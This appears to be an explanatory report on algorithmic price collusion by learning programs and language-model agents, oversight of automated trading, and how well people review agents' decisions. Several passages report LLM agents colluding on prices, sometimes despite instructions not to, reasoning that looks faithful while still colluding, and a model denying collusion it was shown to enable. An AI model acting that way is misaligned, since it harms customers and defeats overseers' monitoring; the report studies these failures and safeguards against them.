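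If the response deterred cheating, cheating would be unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a single undercut usually loses money. But when they calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed behaviour, it earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning. The programs never found such plans because they had stopped experimenting. They were also bad at cooperating with an opponent that did punish undercutting. When the opponent would keep prices high until the first undercut and then compete forever, 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

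This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that in about half of the sessions neither program could do better, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues checked only whether a single deviation was profitable, while their own method allows a program to keep deviating. But Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with the best response, so this may not fully explain the gap. Differences in training also account for some of it. In five pairs trained until their behaviour settled, as in the original study, the gain from the best plan was 10.4%.

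The dispute hardly matters to customers, who pay the high price either way, but it is important to anyone trying to lower that price. A habit shared by two particular programs should break down when one of them is paired with an unfamiliar program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that it did when they reshuffled the pairs with learning turned off. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the original pairs scored 0.669 and the reshuffled pairs scored 0.134.

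*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last even among Q-learning programs that don't punish rivals for undercutting. It also describes earlier work suggesting a remedy, which is to have programs estimate what the prices they didn't try would have earned. In that work, programs that do this compete normally, while programs that learn only from the prices they try can keep prices near the monopoly level. With those estimates, a program can discover that undercutting would be profitable without trying it.

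### Language models learn faster

Q-learning programs start from scratch, and each needs a long and costly training period. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in almost the same simulated market and told each one, in plain language, to maximise its owner's long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and wrote notes for themselves to use later, but they had no other contact with each other. Within 300 rounds, they reached prices well above the competitive level.

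The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents reminded not to take actions that "undermine profitability" earned profits close to those of a monopoly. They set higher prices than agents told that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. A shop owner could write either instruction without thinking about collusion.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether concerns about price wars in the agents' plans were keeping prices up. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These concerns therefore affect prices, but too little to fully explain the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

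The problem persists with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the sellers are less alike. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one difference between sellers at a time.

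| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

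Most differences between pricing agents bring prices down, but a difference in model size doesn't. The larger model tends to lead and the smaller one to follow, which makes it easy for them to coordinate. Three agents also charged higher prices than two did, although they took longer to reach those prices, so adding one competitor isn't always enough to bring prices down.

Patience is harder to control than the table suggests. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the more competitive version of their instructions that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents different time horizons, which may be a clearer instruction than a general preference for early profit.

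Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction not to collude. But *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Riemer and colleagues in which reasoning models colluded in pricing games even when told not to. An owner should probably include the instruction, since it is easy to add, and still check the prices.

### Would this happen in a real market?

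The main objection to the early experiments was that the programs learned too slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 97 years if prices changed once an hour. A shop would not wait that long, and its costs and customers would change many times in the meantime.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train software in a simulation before using it. Their own results weaken the second reply. When they gave trained programs new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but this still took tens of thousands of rounds.

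Q-learning programs probably learn too slowly to collude in shops, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the danger from newer agents. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. Language models need no training in the market.

Another objection is that the experiments pair identical programs, while real firms buy different ones. The evidence on this is mixed. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different versions of the instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent with the more competitive instructions earned more, which gives firms some reason to choose those instructions and might gradually pull prices down. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that larger differences matter more. Real firms' programs may be less varied than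 they seem, though, if many firms buy from the same few suppliers.

The simulated markets are also very simple, with a few sellers, one product each and demand that seldom changes. When Calvano and colleagues added random swings in demand, the profit gain fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%. When an extra seller kept entering and leaving, it fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in many cases. A real shop faces both complications at once, along with thousands of products and occasional delivery problems.

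The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied its effects in a 2024 paper. As *Learning to Charge More* recounts, stations that adopted the software raised their margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped a lone station too. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

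That is what one would expect if the programs were softening competition with each other, but it doesn't show how. They might have learned to collude or followed simple rules of the kind Brown and MacKay describe, but the firms don't publish their code.

Wider evidence is suggestive at most. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a firm can also raise its mark-ups without colluding, by learning which customers will pay more. The 2025 survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes the size of the threat from self-learning software as still in dispute, and that description remains fair.

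### A person among the programs

People can also collude without an agreement, but they find it harder in larger groups. Calvano and colleagues quote a review of laboratory markets in which such collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. They note that some later experiments found more of it. So replacing people with programs probably matters most in markets with three or four sellers, where people would usually compete.

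Experiments that mix human sellers and pricing programs have produced different results. Tobias Werner had people and Q-learning programs sell in the same markets. With two sellers, prices tended to rise, or at least not fall, as programs replaced people. With three, the programs weakened competition only if they were in the majority and the human sellers were inexperienced. Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg used a program with a fixed tit-for-tat rule, which copies what its rivals do. One such program among three sellers was enough to raise prices above those in all-human markets. The human sellers went along with the higher prices and kept most of the benefit, and the firm that used the program earned less than they did.

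A later experiment by Normann, Werner and colleagues is closer to the situation of a manager who can override a program. Some participants could hand their pricing to a program that had learned to collude, while others received its recommendations and could overrule them. People relied on the program more when they could overrule it, yet prices were lower than when people set every price themselves, so human involvement did break the collusion in this experiment.

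These results are easier to reconcile if we consider the overseer's goal. A manager who sees that price cuts lead to price wars has good reason to leave a high price alone. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu on real managers, in which those with strong reasoning skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their rivals and overestimated how much they would gain. If that holds generally, a thoughtful overseer, who works for the shop and not for its customers, is more likely to protect a collusive price than to disturb it.

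The effect of an override also depends on what the manager overrides. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a round, as a manager does when she overrides a single price and then hands control back. Prices returned to their old level within a few rounds, so customers benefited only briefly. Replacing the program itself disrupted collusion far more, at least until the new pair had learned to coordinate. Changing the software once a year may therefore affect the market more than correcting individual prices all day.

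### What a supervisor could see

Suppose a manager, or an official from a competition authority, finds both heater shops charging £55. That would be a cartel price if heaters cost the shops £10 each, but the ordinary competitive price if they cost £32.50. An official would need to know the shops' costs and their customers' habits to tell the difference, and the shops have little reason to help.

Watching the prices move isn't enough either, because when one shop cuts its price and the other follows, the second may be punishing the first or just competing normally. It is more suspicious that the second shop hadn't already cut its own price. With its rival at £55, it could have charged £43.75 and raised its profit that day from £2,025 to £2,278. It may have held back because it feared the response, but it may also never have tried a lower price, or its manager may have been away.

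A supervisor can test pricing software by feeding a copy of it a cut in the rival's price, recording what it does over the next 20 rounds, and working out whether the cut would have been profitable for the rival. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand firms' algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they couldn't do with human managers.

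The price-cut test has to be combined with others. It can't distinguish deliberate punishment from habit, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend also testing a price rise, pairing the program with one it hasn't faced before, and calculating the most profitable response to its pricing. *Learning to Charge More* points out that programs that keep prices high without punishing anyone would pass a test that looks only for punishment. A supervisor who cares about customers should therefore also compare prices with a competitive benchmark, even a rough one.

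The reasons language models write down aren't a reliable enough guide to whether they are colluding. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models in simulated markets. The most collusive model openly stated a goal of cooperating, so reading its reasoning would have helped. But the model whose stated reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Asking the model directly is even less reliable. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents charged collusive prices, yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

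Most shop managers can copy and test their own pricing agent but not a rival's, and a high price may depend on both. An authority that can obtain both programs can test them together, but it has to do so soon. If the programs are still learning, or a supplier updates the model behind them, a month-old copy may no longer behave like the one setting prices.

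## Human control of trading at machine speed

On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A person who spent seven seconds on each trade, like the shop manager with 4,000 price proposals a day, would have needed 324 days of nonstop work to approve them.

Waiting for approval would also lose money, because other traders' programs don't wait. Suppose a dealer offers a share at £50.02, and then news makes it worth £50.40. The dealer's program has to withdraw the offer before another program accepts it. If it waits two seconds for a person to approve the withdrawal, the dealer sells the share for 38p less than it is worth.

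People used to compete to trade first on economic news. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) describes setting up several possible trades before the release of US jobs figures and then rushing to send the right one. He later joined the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. He says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

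People therefore control fast trading mostly before and after the individual order.

| Control | When it acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Before trading starts | Decide how large an order, a position or a loss may get |
| Automatic checks | On each order, almost instantly | Nothing, unless a check blocks an order they still want |
| Monitoring | Seconds or minutes after a trade | Watch positions and respond to alerts |
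| Kill switch | When somebody, or a program, triggers it | Decide whether to cancel the firm's waiting orders and block new ones |
| Exchange-wide halt | When prices move too far | Use the pause to work out what has happened |
| Review | Days or months later | Reconstruct events and change the limits |

Each control has gaps. A limit of £1 million per order, for instance, won't stop a faulty program from sending 500 such orders, so a firm also needs a limit on the total.

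### What the rules ask of named people

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject any that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The broker must control these checks itself and can't leave them to a customer. Surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders.

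European rules say more about who does what. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set limits and notify their regulator. A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, assigns particular jobs:

- Somebody designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.
- The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds.
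- Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must be able to use the kill switch themselves or directly reach someone who can, at all times.
- If an algorithm repeats a trade too many times, the system must switch it off until a designated person restarts it.
- A firm that wants to send an order its own checks have blocked needs the risk team to verify it and a designated person to authorise it.

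The kill switch must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can stop orders from one source without stopping the rest.

RTS 6 involves a person only for exceptions, restarts and new software. This works best when software stays the same until somebody updates it. What counts as a substantial update is much less clear for an agent that learns from every trade, or one that runs on a language model its supplier can change overnight.

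### Three trading failures

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then largely recovered, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). To protect its shareholdings, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

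The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, which created a feedback loop. If the market traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, the program would sell 18,000, even though no new buyer had appeared. On the day, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their own holdings. The fund completed its sale in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours, using people and several programs that took price and time into account.

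The limits set beforehand failed because nobody had given the program a minimum price. The futures exchange's automatic halt did work, as buyers returned after it stopped trading for five seconds and prices soon began to recover.

An automatic pause helped when it stopped everyone in one market, but firms trading individual shares stopped separately, which made things worse. Many of their programs had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and some firms then withdrew altogether. With few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at placeholder bids as low as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier.

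Knight's failure was more basic. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital Americas, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. On the eighth, customers' orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which kept buying and selling without tracking whether the orders had been filled. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

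Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Nearly all of Knight's controls failed. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing blocked further orders once the account passed it. Its monitoring tool relied on a person to notice a problem, and staff had no written procedure for when to disconnect the system. Staff eventually stopped the system, the only control that worked, but they could have done so much sooner by disconnecting it before looking for the cause. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule and also found fault with the chief executive's annual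 certificate.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a London trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 final notice to Citigroup Global Markets describes a pop-up listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader dismissed it without scrolling down to read the rest, which the system allowed.

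Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, but Citigroup had no block that would have rejected the whole order. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Staff monitoring trades were too slow to pass on alerts. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and some European indices had briefly dropped. UK regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

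Less than 1% of what got past the blocks was sold, because the program was slow. That slowness probably did more good than any of the warnings, because it gave the trader time to cancel the order. Firms can arrange for a program to trade slowly in advance. People are much better at cancelling an order they know is wrong than at working out what is wrong while losses mount, as Knight's staff had to do.

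### What learning agents add

The programs in these three cases followed instructions that people had written, but a program that learns develops its own way of trading, which its manager may not fully understand.

Hall illustrates the danger with a well-known image recognition experiment. Researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see any difference, and a neural network then identified it as a gibbon with great confidence. A tiny change in prices might likewise switch a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell". People can easily see that the network is wrong about the panda, but a manager watching the trades couldn't easily tell whether the network had made an error or detected something real, so overriding it would be a guess.

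Learning programs might also collude. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), using simulated traders with some information about an asset's true value. In an invented example of what traders could gain by colluding, two funds know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112, and every 10,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by £1.

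| | Each fund buys | Final price | Profit for each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funds compete | 40,000 | £108 | £160,000 |
| The funds hold back | 30,000 | £106 | £180,000 |

The funds earn more by holding back, but the price ends up further from what the share is worth, so other investors learn less from it. Hall reports that the simulated traders earned almost as much as a full cartel in some settings, and that prices became less informative and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price.

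The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. In calm markets, they learned to treat an unusually large price move as a sign that another program had traded too heavily, and to respond by trading heavily themselves. In noisy markets, they became too cautious. A program that lost money on a bold trade through bad luck avoided bold trades from then on, so it never learned that they were usually profitable.

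These results come from a simulation, but slow learning is a weaker objection for trading than for shops. The 850,000 rounds would take 97 years at one price an hour, but about seven weeks of US trading days at one trade a second. Real markets change a good deal in that time, which may still prevent the programs from settling.

The usual controls would miss this kind of collusion, because colluding programs place orders that are too small and price and size checks flag only those that are too large.

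*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), shows one way learning programs can harm themselves. The paper simulates investors who must decide whether to keep their money in a fund or withdraw it. A weak fund fails whatever they do, and a strong one survives even if everyone withdraws. A fund in between survives only if enough investors stay.

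When the investors were Q-learning programs, they all withdrew even from strong funds. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then won't sit on a cold stove either. Suppose that withdrawing always returns £95, while staying returns £120 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, or £108 on average. A program that has learned the correct value of £108 then experiences one failure. With a learning speed of 0.15, its estimate drops to 0.85 × £108, or about £92. Withdrawing now looks better, and a program that always withdraws can't find out that its new estimate is too low. (The figures are invented, and a program that still experiments now and then might recover.)

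This resembles the excessive caution of the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's noisy markets, except that here caution makes all the programs poorer instead of enriching them at other people's expense.

Language models did not withdraw from strong funds. For funds of middling strength, some models stayed and others withdrew, even though the models and their instructions were identical. Anand and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and traced the split to different beliefs about what the other investors would do. Economic theory allows either outcome for such funds, and the prompt gave the models no reason to prefer one.

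Testing one copy of an agent therefore doesn't show a firm how 100 copies will behave. The result is also some evidence against the common fear that agents built on the same model will all trade alike, since these copies often disagreed.

Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' beliefs more similar and led them to act alike. The Q-learning programs ignored the extra information. Anand and colleagues suggest providing such information as a remedy for the language models' unpredictability, but it may not make the fund safer, because investors who act alike can all withdraw their money at the same time. Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which pause trading or withdrawals during a panic and don't require anyone to know what kind of software the investors use.

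### How the Bank of England's position changed

In his 2024 speech, Hall said trading algorithms should have built-in loss limits and human oversight with a kill switch. He compared using such algorithms to running a human trading desk, where "the buck stops with the manager". A manager who uses a complex model can't escape blame by saying that it behaved differently from its simplified explanation, since the manager could have chosen a simpler model. Hall thought it safer to use neural networks to discover trading signals and more predictable software to trade on them, which he understood some firms were already doing.

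Hall also worried that if the best-performing models attract most of the money, traders may become more alike and the market more fragile. He compared this with the 1990s, when many traders copied the methods of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, until it nearly collapsed in 1998. He imagined an algorithm that profits from predicting other traders' behaviour and learns that it earns most when markets are unstable. It might behave well on ordinary days but make a shock worse as soon as one arrived. He therefore wanted firms to test algorithms against extreme and deliberately hostile conditions, and to repeat the tests regularly because the algorithms can change.

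In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised a "wait-and-see approach" that it said exposed the public to potential harm (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*). Breeden (2026) rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, where many agents sell at once and deepen a market fall.

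By June, Breeden was saying that a person couldn't be in the loop for every action, and also that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

Breeden's view is compatible with Hall's. She said that the person he holds responsible for an algorithm can't be present for everything it does. But a manager has limited power over a danger that arises from many firms' agents acting together. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) asks whether regulators can see such behaviour and have the means to contain it. It says that the outputs of more autonomous AI are hard to predict and constrain, but that firms might rely on it more directly in trading if it starts to outperform older models in tests.

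The Bank is studying herding before it happens, together with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Their Project Logos puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. They can also test remedies, such as giving agents goals that include the public interest, or halting the whole market. The ECB results suggest the type of software will matter a lot, so a simulation that uses only language models may miss the worst runs.

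Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control individual agents and interactions between agents.

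Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The committee also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each one did exactly what its owner intended. Trouble can also spread through shared suppliers. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK regulators' October survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed, so a faulty update could affect many firms at once.

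### What happens when somebody presses the switch

In *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, Popowicz (2026) reported on 30 September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wants an AI kill switch before new regulation arrives. Breeden raised the idea of a broader one that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. However, stopping a system can also cause damage.

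Cancelling a firm's orders doesn't undo its trades. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of shares and its program is about to sell £100 million of futures to protect it against a fall. If somebody stops the program before the sale, a 3% fall in the shares costs the fund £3 million. A partial stop avoids this by allowing only trades that reduce the fund's risk. That works if the fault lies in how the program chooses new positions, but after a fault like Knight's, staff couldn't trust the program to reduce risk either. They would have to close the positions themselves, and they should practise doing so.

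A switch can also remove buyers when they are most needed, as the Flash Crash showed. Under Article 17, firms that use algorithms to offer continuous buying and selling prices must keep doing so for a set part of the day, except in exceptional circumstances, which are likely to include a crash. A better response is to halt the whole market briefly, so that no firm has to trade while the others are absent. US exchanges now pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far, and in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%.

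Payments are harder to pause than trading. If an agent manages a bank's cash as well as its trading, switching it off could leave other banks waiting for money they need for their own payments. The July Bank of England report emphasises that payment systems must produce clear and legally certain outcomes even under stress, and that somebody has to provide cash when payments fail or need reversing. Banks could keep payments separate from trading agents and have a simpler system ready to take over. This costs money and gives up some of the efficiency of using a single agent, but staff could then stop the trading agent without first working out who would go unpaid.

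Traders may also respond to the switch before anybody uses it. In January 2016 China began to halt share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell had reason to rush, and the market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the scheme. US markets hit their own 7% threshold four times in March 2020 without closing early, so halts don't always cause a rush to sell. China's two thresholds were very close together, which probably increased the pressure to sell. Learning agents might discover on their own that selling just before a halt is advantageous.

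The case for a kill switch inside each firm is strong, since Knight's losses grew for as long as its system kept running. The need for a separate market-wide switch for AI is less clear. To use one, an official would have to decide within minutes that AI had caused a fall in prices and identify which orders to stop. EU rules help identify the orders by requiring firms to record which algorithm was behind each one. Halting all trading avoids both problems, but it also stops traders who might have steadied the price.

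### Agents in ordinary people's accounts

Individual investors can now delegate trading to AI agents too. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker, began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated share-trading account. Robinhood (2026) tells them that the agent may place individual orders without their input, and that its strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Public, another broker, had started offering agents on 31 March, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June.

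Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. But Robinhood classifies the agent as a third-party tool that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and its terms make customers responsible for all the agent's trades. Under the EU's rules, a professional firm would divide the work of authorising an algorithm, monitoring it and checking on the people who use it. A Robinhood customer does all of this alone, and may be at work or asleep when the agent trades.

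On 23 June the Democratic members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about trading by AI agents. Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) summarises their main concerns, including whether the SEC had evaluated the risks to markets and consumers, and what legal responsibilities fall on brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. According to Finder, they argued that describing agents as third-party tools could let brokers avoid the usual protections for investors. They also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' prediction software, which the agency had dropped in 2025.

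Under the market access rule, a broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must still check its price and size. But those checks weren't written to judge whether a trade suits the customer, and they do little about herding, which the letter also raised. If 200,000 customers used the same agent and it sold $5,000 of one share for each of them, the sales would total $1 billion, not far short of Citigroup's $1.4 billion, yet no single order would look unusual. A broker could spot the pattern among its own customers, but perhaps only the agent's developer could see it across several brokers. The letter asks the SEC when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser at all.

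## How well people review an agent's decisions

The Citigroup trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings, and Knight's staff left 97 emails unread, so people at both firms failed to stop a bad decision when they could have. Reviewers can also do harm by stopping good decisions. When an agent is nearly always right, its reviewer sees far more good decisions than bad ones, so overruling even a small share of the good ones can cancel the benefit of catching errors.

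### The arithmetic of review

As an invented example, suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 prices and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. The manager who reviews them catches 60% of the errors and replaces them with good prices, but she also replaces 4% of the good prices with wrong ones. She fixes 30 errors and introduces 38, which leaves 58 wrong prices and raises the error rate to 5.8%. To bring the rate below the original 5%, she would have to catch more than 76% of the errors or wrongly replace fewer than about 3.2% of the good prices.

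Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. With costs included, review is worth having if

share wrong × catch rate × cost of an error > share right × false override rate × cost of a wrong override + cost of reviewing

If a missed error costs £100 and a wrong override costs £5, the same manager saves £3.00 per decision by catching errors and loses 19p through wrong overrides. Her review is worthwhile as long as it costs less than £2.81, which pays for about eight minutes of her time at £20 an hour.

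Some errors are that lopsided. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing software that priced a textbook at $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. But a simple price floor would have stopped the penny prices without human review. The formula should include only the cost of errors that automatic checks miss.

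The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. The third column of this table ignores the cost of the manager's time.

| Agent's error rate | Error rate after review | How many times costlier an error must be for review to break even | Value of each review in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 1.3 | £2.81 |
| 2% | 4.7% | 3.3 | £1.00 |
| 1% | 4.4% | 6.6 | £0.40 |
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 67 | −£0.14 |

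With the best of these agents, the manager's review would lose the shop money even if she were unpaid. The table may also overstate her value, because it assumes she catches 60% of errors whichever agent she reviews. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. The errors that reliable agents still make are probably also less obvious. However, owners tend to give better agents bigger decisions, and an error in a year-long supply contract costs far more than an error in the price of a kettle.

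If each review takes a minute and costs 33p, review in this example costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.9%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for deciding when to stop: the owner divides 3 by the acceptable error rate and checks that many decisions of the same kind. Here she could stop after roughly 340 decisions without an error. That record may still mislead her if rivals have since changed their own software.

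### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes reviewers catch fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The manager will therefore probably review prices less well if she can accept one with a click but has to fill in a form to refuse it. The bias also varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public on an identification task, and measured automation bias at 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

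Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. But Hyrax, a software website, describes a test in which people facing 1,053 dangerous commands stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in them. Still, the fall within a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

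If the retailer's manager caught only 5% of errors, each of her reviews would be worth 6p, or about 11 seconds of her time.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers told interviewers that they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, which is a problem for a firm that treats a high approval rate as a reason to give its agent more discretion.

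Reviewers may not notice how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, and they were confident even though they missed defects that caused no visible trouble. A pricing manager would make the same mistake if she confirmed that a price was within its limits but didn't check whether it was based on a rival's week-old price.

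Reviewers also check less when they believe the agent rarely makes mistakes, at least when the reviewers are language models. *Counting the Bandages* tested models that reviewed drafts with an error rate of 30%. Models told the true rate looked something up in all 40 reviews, while models told it was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40. Telling them to treat the record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, they called the figure unverified but still checked nothing. People might be more suspicious, though the approval figures aren't encouraging.

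Few of these studies involve prices or purchases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks, so a firm shouldn't assume its reviewers would catch the same share of errors as the people in these studies.

### Overriding good decisions

Research on people trusting algorithms too little began before language models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), let people bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, one explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, and take a machine's error as proof that the whole system is faulty but blame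 a person's error on circumstances.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. This is a little worrying because firms usually choose experienced people as reviewers.

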